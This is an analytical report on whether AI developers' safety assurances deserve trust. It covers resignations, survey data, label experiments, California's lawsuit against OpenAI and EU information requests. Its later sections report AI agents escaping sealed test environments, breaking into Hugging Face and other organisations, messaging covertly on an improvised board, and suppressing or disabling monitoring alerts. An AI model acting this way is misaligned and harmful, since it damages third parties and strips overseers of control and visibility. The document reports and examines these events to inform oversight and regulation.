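Employees know more than the public, and some have given up money to speak. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he also gained attention from his post, which received more than 125 million views.

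Coxon's main claim was a forecast, which could be wrong even if he was sincere. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to win would make companies cut corners. Admitting that he had not seen this happen makes him a more credible witness, but it also means his testimony is not evidence that Anthropic had already compromised safety.

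Coxon also said that senior people at AI companies express more fear in private than in the press, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If so, their public statements understate their fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade but thought that current models posed little risk.

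David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, had worked more closely on the company's safety assurances. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying this approach began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving those problems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

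Press accounts of the essay describe a complaint about haste and culture and mention no allegation that the reports contained false figures. Robinson's testimony therefore gives more reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement about how much risk is acceptable than to doubt its published test results. It also supports the point about sincere optimism, because if he is right, the people writing a reassuring conclusion may believe it.

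Resignations are a biased sample, because employees who think their company is careful have no reason to quit and write an essay about it. But the silence of those who stay is weak evidence of safety when they might lose their jobs or shares for speaking. Anthropic's February policy bars contractual terms that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, so its staff's silence is slightly more reassuring.

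### Whether warnings deserve more credit

A company that says its product is dangerous rather than safe seems to be speaking against its own interest, and people usually find such statements more credible. Courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand evidence because the speaker would probably not have said something so damaging to themselves unless it were true.

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that AI posed a risk of extinction. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) quoted an analyst who called this "without precedent". But critics saw a possible commercial motive. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing AI developers, which might have left a few established companies in control of the market.

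A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power to customers and investors. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies access so that they could fix the flaws. The decision protected the public and gave up some sales, but it also publicized the model's abilities.

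Suppose half of new models are dangerous and developers issue warnings about 60% of those. If warnings only lose them business, they might warn about just 5% of harmless models, and the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous would be

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05),

or about 92%. If warnings also impress investors, and developers issue them for 40% of harmless models, the chance falls to 60%. These figures are invented, but a warning, like an assurance, tells people little if a false one costs the speaker nothing.

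One way to judge a warning is therefore to ask what the speaker risked or gave up by making it. A developer gives up more by withholding a finished model than by warning about one that does not exist yet. Of Hubinger's two statements, the alarming one concerned future systems and the reassuring one concerned the models that Anthropic was selling. Both may be true, but only the second helps sales. General warnings have also become riskier to make, now that President Trump has called some of them a "Hoax" and people suing the companies have begun to quote them.

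Admitting poor control of a model is also different from claiming that the model is powerful. Customers may want a model that can find flaws in any browser, but hardly anyone wants one that breaks into strangers' computers without its owner noticing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April. That disclosure was much less flattering to Anthropic than the news that Mythos was too powerful to release.

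### The companies' best reply

Disclosures like this support the companies' best reply, because a developer that wanted only to reassure people would not have looked for break-ins that nobody else had reported. Anthropic looked only after a competitor's failure had become public, and it may have expected the break-ins to be discovered anyway, but some companies would have waited to see whether they were.

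The companies can also defend changing a promise openly, since anyone who finds they cannot keep a promise should tell the people relying on it as soon as possible. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that officially breaking the commitments showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", although he thought Anthropic had damaged people's trust. By that standard, Anthropic handled its promise to pause better than OpenAI handled its promise of computing power, because outsiders could see exactly what Anthropic had withdrawn and argue about it. But giving notice doesn't restore the lost protection, and a company that withdraws one major promise, even openly, gives people reason to expect that it might withdraw the next.

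The strongest part of the reply is that discounting every assurance equally could produce the dishonesty people suspect, because companies would gain nothing by testing carefully or publishing bad results. Suppose a frank report costs a developer $5 million in lost sales but brings in $8 million from customers who value frankness. The developer gains by publishing it. If those customers decide that all developers are equally untrustworthy, the $8 million disappears and a sensible developer publishes something bland.

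This is a good argument against discounting every statement equally, but not against discounting. People can give more weight to a statement that is damaging to the company or easy to check, and less to one that any company would have made. On that basis, Anthropic's admission that its models broke into three organisations deserves more credit than its judgement that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. Its promises about what it will do under pressure from competitors deserve the least credit, because it has already withdrawn one of them under that pressure.

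## Whether users act on safety assurances

Each of the four views about when an assurance deserves acceptance also implies what would sway a sensible user. On the first view, an official endorsement would; on the second, evidence that others can check; and on the third, a serious penalty for the company if the assurance is wrong. On the fourth, the company's own word should make little difference. Experiments come closer than surveys to showing how these things affect what users do, because surveys record only what people say.

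### What Americans say

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between February 17 and 23. In the survey, 59% had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. 67% said the same of the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

The share of people lacking confidence in companies was also 59% in 2024, because a fall from 60% to 53% among Republicans offset a rise from 59% to 65% among Democrats (both groups include people who only lean towards the party). These opinions probably reflect politics as well as what the companies did.

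Other pollsters used different wording and found similar distrust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covered all businesses. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September about the leaders of AI companies, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

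Some opinions hardly changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Comparing results from two pollsters is risky, but many people had evidently formed this opinion before the summer.

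Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. Of those polled, 89% supported making AI companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before release. When asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 33% did not feel able to judge.

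In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI because the companies wanted to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine.

In an undated Gallup survey, 72% of respondents said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The percentages add up to more than 100, so many respondents evidently wanted more than one kind of tester.

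These answers fit the second view best, since people want published results and testers who don't work for the developer. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and someone who supports a law that makes companies publish system cards may never open one.

Most of these questions also measure general attitudes to companies, and few respondents probably had a particular assurance in mind. Verasight came closest to asking about one when it asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Most of the public may usually not hear developers' assurances, and so neither accept nor reject them.

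### Trust in other countries

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. However, in a Pew survey the same year, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. The two surveys differed by 13 points on nearly the same question, so small differences between countries mean little.

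Trust in companies also varies by country. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 37% of Britons trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with an average of 47% across 32 countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI almost entirely in English-speaking developed countries.

People tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study summarised by Stanford HAI. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work, and trust there was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that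 people in emerging economies also saw more benefits. Because the survey was online, it over-represented young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, though the researchers say the differences between countries remain after allowing for age and education.

When use of AI and trust in it rise together, the use could easily be causing the trust. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot, for example, may come to trust it. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users in a year, and trust rose along with use, according to Morning Consult. In the United States, use has grown without a similar rise in trust.

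### Why people use what they distrust

About 49% of US adults told Pew in February that they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Pew changed its wording between the two surveys, so the increase is approximate. Confidence in the companies stayed the same over that period, so a general rise in confidence does not explain the increase in use.

Some people use chatbots even though they distrust the companies that make them. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% lack confidence in the companies, at least 8% must do both, because the two figures add up to 108%. Using Quinnipiac's figure of 74% for distrust of AI leaders raises the minimum overlap to 23% of adults, or nearly half of all users. This calculation combines two surveys from different months, but the real overlap is probably larger than the minimum. Young adults are among the heaviest users, and 48% of those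 under 30 told Pew that AI would be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

Users are somewhat more trusting of AI than adults overall, but most still lack even moderate trust. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults.

Convenience is an obvious reason to use AI anyway. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive. They notice this benefit every day, while the harms that developers give assurances about are mostly rare or far off.

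Lack of choice explains less about why people use chatbots. About half of American adults don't use them, and 60% of those non-users cite lack of interest, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Lack of choice matters more where someone else has decided that AI will be used. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Some of those workers presumably had little say in whether to use them.

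People who want a chatbot but distrust every developer also have no better alternative, and they can't reward the safest company unless they believe one is safer than the others. Anthropic has made safety part of its brand, yet only 6% of adults used its model Claude in February, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had a long head start, so the gap is weak evidence about whether safety matters to users, but it gives no sign that a reputation for caution attracts large numbers of them.

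Most people see some risk to themselves from AI, not only to others. In Pew's survey, 71% thought AI would make their own personal information less secure. The survey also found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected one on themselves, a fairly small gap.

A better explanation is that giving up chatbots would not protect users from what they fear most. Someone who worries that AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon would be no safer after cancelling a subscription. That person can consistently reject Anthropic's "low" rating for catastrophic risk and still use Claude to plan a holiday. A driver who distrusts a car's brakes has a much stronger reason to stop driving it, because stopping removes the danger to the driver.

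Using a chatbot may itself also reassure people. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point to ease of use and natural-sounding language as reasons these systems feel so safe. The paper draws on existing research and company documents, and does not measure how much these qualities contribute to that feeling.

None of these surveys asked people why they use products from companies they distrust, so an explanation based on the polls alone would be a guess. An experiment on warning labels provides more direct evidence on the effect of conversation.

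### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would protect people from such a model. They analysed results from 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot and received eight replies. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

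The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they thought they had been in the right and whether they should do something to repair the relationship.

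The simple AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, perhaps because participants already knew they were talking to a machine. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
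|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Even the largest effect, 0.18, is small. If one person were picked at random from the group that saw the flattery warning and another from the group that saw no label, the person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time. With a label that had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

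Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. Their title overstates the results. The effect on people's belief that they had been in the right (−0.09) was nearly as large as the effect on their trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The plausible range for belief in being right extended to −0.20, so a worthwhile effect is still possible. There is stronger evidence that warnings failed to increase willingness to repair the relationship, since the longer warning almost certainly had no useful effect on it.

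The researchers suggest three reasons why warnings might fail. People may be responding to the feeling that the chatbot understands and cares about them, which neither warning reduced. They may accept that flattery sways other people but not themselves. Or the warning may make them think they now understand the chatbot, and so rely on it more. The first explanation fits what Carson and colleagues say about conversation, though the experiment did not test it separately.

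These results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a company that calls its model safe, because participants saw a warning rather than an assurance. But if a warning displayed for the whole conversation barely changed how participants acted, a reassuring sentence on a launch page that most users never visit probably changes even less. The results also matter for lawsuits over harm to users, because a warning may not have protected someone who read it.

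### Certifying a financial adviser

An experiment in Germany tested assurances more directly, measuring reliance by how much money people would invest. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. Any money they held back would lose value to inflation.

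Three of the four groups had an AI adviser called FinBot. One was told nothing about its quality. Another was told that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified it. The third was told that FinBot was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. Unlike ordinary testing, which covers only some of the situations a system will meet, such a proof covers every possible input, but only for the property it proves. The fourth group had a certified human adviser named Holger Müller.

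| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three versions of FinBot were not statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues take the higher median for the verified version as a hint that a seal might affect behaviour without people noticing, but the data are too noisy to show this. By a rough calculation from the published figures, verification could have had any effect on the average investment from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

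Stated trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested, but neither the certificate nor the proof increased that trust. People who heard about the proof did feel that they understood FinBot better than people who heard nothing.

The researchers then told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain trusted the adviser more, by 1.25 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one told of a gain would be the more trusting about 81% of the time. This effect was much larger than the effect of any certificate, even though the researchers had told both groups that market conditions were partly responsible for the adviser's performance.

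If AI users think the same way, a few hundred helpful answers will increase their trust more than any system card. Such experience is a reasonable way to judge whether a chatbot writes good emails, but it reveals little about the risk of rare disasters, because a model may work perfectly well until it causes one.

Two features of the experiment may have weakened the seals' effect. The money was imaginary, so participants lost no real money if they chose badly. They were also told the limits of each seal, which few companies would disclose beside their own. The certified group read that certification did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and the verified group read that the proof did not guarantee proper standards and processes.

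### Who people want behind a label

For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed sixteen people who work with or study AI about prototype labels for AI models. The prototypes, based on the European Union's energy labels, graded models on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. They gave no overall safety grade, and the interviewees knew more about AI than the public does, but the problems they raised would also apply to a safety label.

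Many wanted a "central", "official" or "independent" body to issue the labels, which is close to the first view, but they struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about the issuer's objectivity. They feared, for instance, that someone might bribe it or that companies might trick the system, as one interviewee said they had with organic food. Others would let developers certify themselves if anyone could access the method and check the result, as the second view would suggest. One interviewee thought how well something worked mattered more than who had published it, and the German participants seem to have judged their advisers the same way.

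Labels can also mislead people who trust them. On the prototype labels, "robustness" meant that small, deliberate changes to the input did not cause the model to make errors, but one interviewee took it to mean that the model rarely made things up.

### Why studies of labels disagree

Fischer and colleagues cite a study of online shopping in which labels did not increase trust, and a later study by some of the same researchers in which labels were highly effective. Studies of AI labels also disagree, with one finding that the labels increased trust and another, led by Wischnewski, finding no evidence that they did.

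How much people already trust a product may explain some of this. According to one theory, a label helps when people have moderate doubts about a product but adds little once they trust it. For example, a seal might help an unknown online shop but not a famous bank. However, FinBot's average trust score without a label was close to the middle of the scale, so this theory does not obviously explain why its certificate failed.

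People may also fail to understand a label, or misunderstand it in the company's favour. Tausch and colleagues describe research on WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business practices and security. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. In an experiment that measured only trust, the seal would appear successful, even though the extra trust came from a misunderstanding.

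Studies also differ in whether they measure what people say about certification or what they do. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said that certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certification made no significant difference to what people did. Both results can be right, because people who consider certificates important in general may still pay little attention to a particular one. The case for certification depends on buyers acting on it, so surveys showing that people like certificates do little to support that case.

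### An experiment on a real assurance

None of these experiments tested a real developer's statements about the safety of its own model. The warning-label participants talked to a chatbot instructed to flatter them, FinBot was fictional, and Fischer's labels were prototypes.

A better test of the four views would give people a real model and randomly vary what they are told about its safety. One group would be told nothing, and a second would read the developer's statement. Three more groups would read the same statement with one addition each: an endorsement from a licensed verifier, test results that outsiders could repeat, or a notice that the state could fine the company heavily if the statement was false. If the fourth view is correct, the second group should behave much like the first. Each of the other three views predicts that a different addition will change people's behavior.

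The researchers would need to measure acceptance and reliance separately. They could ask participants whether they believed the statement, then record how often participants checked the model's answers when a mistake would cost them real money. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and five groups of that size would need 3,500 people.

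That design would show what sways people, but not whether it sways them in the right direction. To test that, researchers would have to give half of each group a model that made more mistakes, with test results that accurately reported them. People who had read the results should then check the worse model more often. If they relied on both models equally, the presence of test results would be reassuring them, whatever the results were. For ethical reasons the tasks would have to be harmless, such as a quiz with small cash prizes, so even a good experiment would reveal little about how people respond to assurances about catastrophes.

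## When regulators stop relying on developers' own accounts

Users who doubt an AI developer's assurances can do little except stop using the product, but regulators can ask for the supporting records and, if the law allows, punish a developer that withholds them. Regulators rarely start by demanding proof, because it takes staff, money and time, and developers often volunteer a good deal of information. But in 2026, California's attorney general and the European Commission both decided that developers had not volunteered enough. In December, a British public institute tested two OpenAI models and agreed with the company's own assessment of them.

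### What California accepted in 2025

In early September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT. They told the company that neither it nor its industry was where it needed to be on safety. But Bonta did not prescribe a remedy, saying, "We leave it to them for the how" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

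On September 23, after talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by what the company was doing to protect children who use chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He was not commenting on how OpenAI tested experimental models, which he later sued over.

Bonta and Jennings were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Bonta supervises charities in California and could have obstructed the plan. On October 27 he agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding*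 (2025). The table lists the main commitments on safety and control, and how each allowed Bonta to check compliance.

| OpenAI's commitment | What the attorney general would receive |
|---|---|
| In safety and security decisions, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Nothing specific to these decisions |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require protective measures, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | The contract that gives the committee its approval rights, and advance notice of material changes to its authority |
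| The committee's chair stays off the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director does too | Nothing specific, though outsiders can see who sits on each board |
| The nonprofit keeps control of the company, which keeps the same mission | At least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Nothing specific to these risks |

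OpenAI also agreed to publish an annual report on its mission, make senior executives available to Bonta's office every quarter, and give the office timely information about its operations. Delaware's terms were similar and included advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

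In the agreement's last clause, Bonta declared that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations, which the company had asserted were true. This was real reliance, because he gave up his objection and much of his bargaining power based on what OpenAI had told him. He did not have to believe everything the company said to do this. Lawyers write such clauses partly so that the person relying can complain later if a statement turns out to be false. Bonta also made his decision conditional on OpenAI having left out no important facts, and he reserved all his rights.

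California wanted economic benefits from the deal as well as safety. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. An official with those interests has some reason to accept an assurance that an official concerned only with safety would question further.

The commitments mostly concerned who would make safety decisions and whose interests they would serve. OpenAI did not agree to report a model's escape from a test, to hand over test results or to let the state inspect its test environments. Bonta could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review corporate changes such as a transfer of control. Even if he had received everything the agreement specifically promised him, he might still not have known whether OpenAI's test environments were secure.

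Critics saw a different weakness at the time. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) raised unanswered questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent of the company it was supposed to control. OpenAI did not respond to the news outlet's request for details.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Nine months after the agreement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of a test, but they were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

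A single escape through an unknown software flaw would not prove carelessness. But OpenAI had already had several warnings, according to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. Agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

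It is unclear whether the safety committee failed, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew about the earlier escapes. The committee seems to have some power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. But these agents did their damage during testing, before the committee's approval was needed for a release. The committee could use any authority to stop a dangerous test only if it knew the test was going wrong. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company.

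OpenAI's written rules had a similar gap. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. This framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. So the framework that exposed OpenAI to fines in California covered relatively little of the kind of activity that went wrong in July.

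### From an agreement to a lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At the end of the month he served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said developers had a moral and legal responsibility to make sure their models did not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. He was now asking in detail about "the how", which he had left to OpenAI a year earlier.

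Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit contrasts the company's public claims of strict control and constant oversight with what it allegedly did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office accused OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous.

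Some of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Bonta noted in the complaint that the company reported in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

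The state's figure of 80 incidents counts losses of control that the company reported, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". But an agent that briefly gets around a restriction and one that breaks into another company may both count as a loss of control. At least one other case was serious. The state alleges that in June an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

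Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the company gave him a little material that was already public, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the material was nearly useless to the state, because an investigator has to compare a public statement about oversight with what staff were writing to each other at the time to find out whether it was misleading.

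OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The company says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. It also says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

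Both sides could be telling the truth about the investigation. A company decides what to present in a briefing, so OpenAI may have briefed officials often without answering the questions that a subpoena lets the state ask. The independent report is better evidence than another statement from OpenAI would have been, and a company that cared only about publicity might not have published it. But OpenAI commissioned the report, and even a thorough report on Hugging Face would not answer the state's questions about the other losses of control.

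OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This is a fair argument for industry-wide rules, but a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a company that knew the problem was widespread had more reason to be careful about promising constant oversight.

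The lawsuit may matter more for what it uncovers than for any fine. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a different way of counting could make it much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring changes. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

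### What the European Commission asked for

Bonta had to build his case on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, whereas the European Commission has powers written for AI. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and first used its investigative powers less than a month later, when it sent formal requests for information. A law firm's note published by Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, although accounts differ on the exact day.

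The AI Office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. It asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they were complying with copyright law. On this subject, it seems to have used compulsion only with companies that had not volunteered any information.

The other set of requests concerned safety, and covered the security of models, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. The Commission has not named the recipients, so this account relies on Euronews's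 reporting, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models.

Documents can be insufficient without being false, because a company that volunteers them chooses which ones to send and may honestly leave out what a regulator most needs. Virkkunen said the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. After break-ins by both companies' models, neither company could expect a general assurance on this point to be enough.

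A provider can also be fined for a bad answer to a formal request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The word "incomplete" matters because a company can mislead an official with true statements that leave out important facts.

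If the answers are still inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. This lets the Commission rely on its own findings instead of the developer's account, provided it has staff who can run the tests.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a test that went wrong

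Lawyers quoted in coverage of the investigation argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. This exclusion is sensible because researchers need to try out models they may never sell. A strict reading would exempt whatever happens inside a laboratory.

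One reply is that Article 55 tells providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little point if development were always beyond the Act's reach. Another is that the answer may also depend on the facts, because the exclusion is a much better argument for an unreleased model than for one already on sale. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when the agents escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

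The lawyers could answer that Article 55 applies only once a provider has put the model on the market, and that the provider must then review how it was developed. On that reading, the Commission could examine how OpenAI had built a model it sells in Europe but could not punish the company for an accident with an experimental one. The text seems to allow either reading, and the EU's courts may eventually have to choose.

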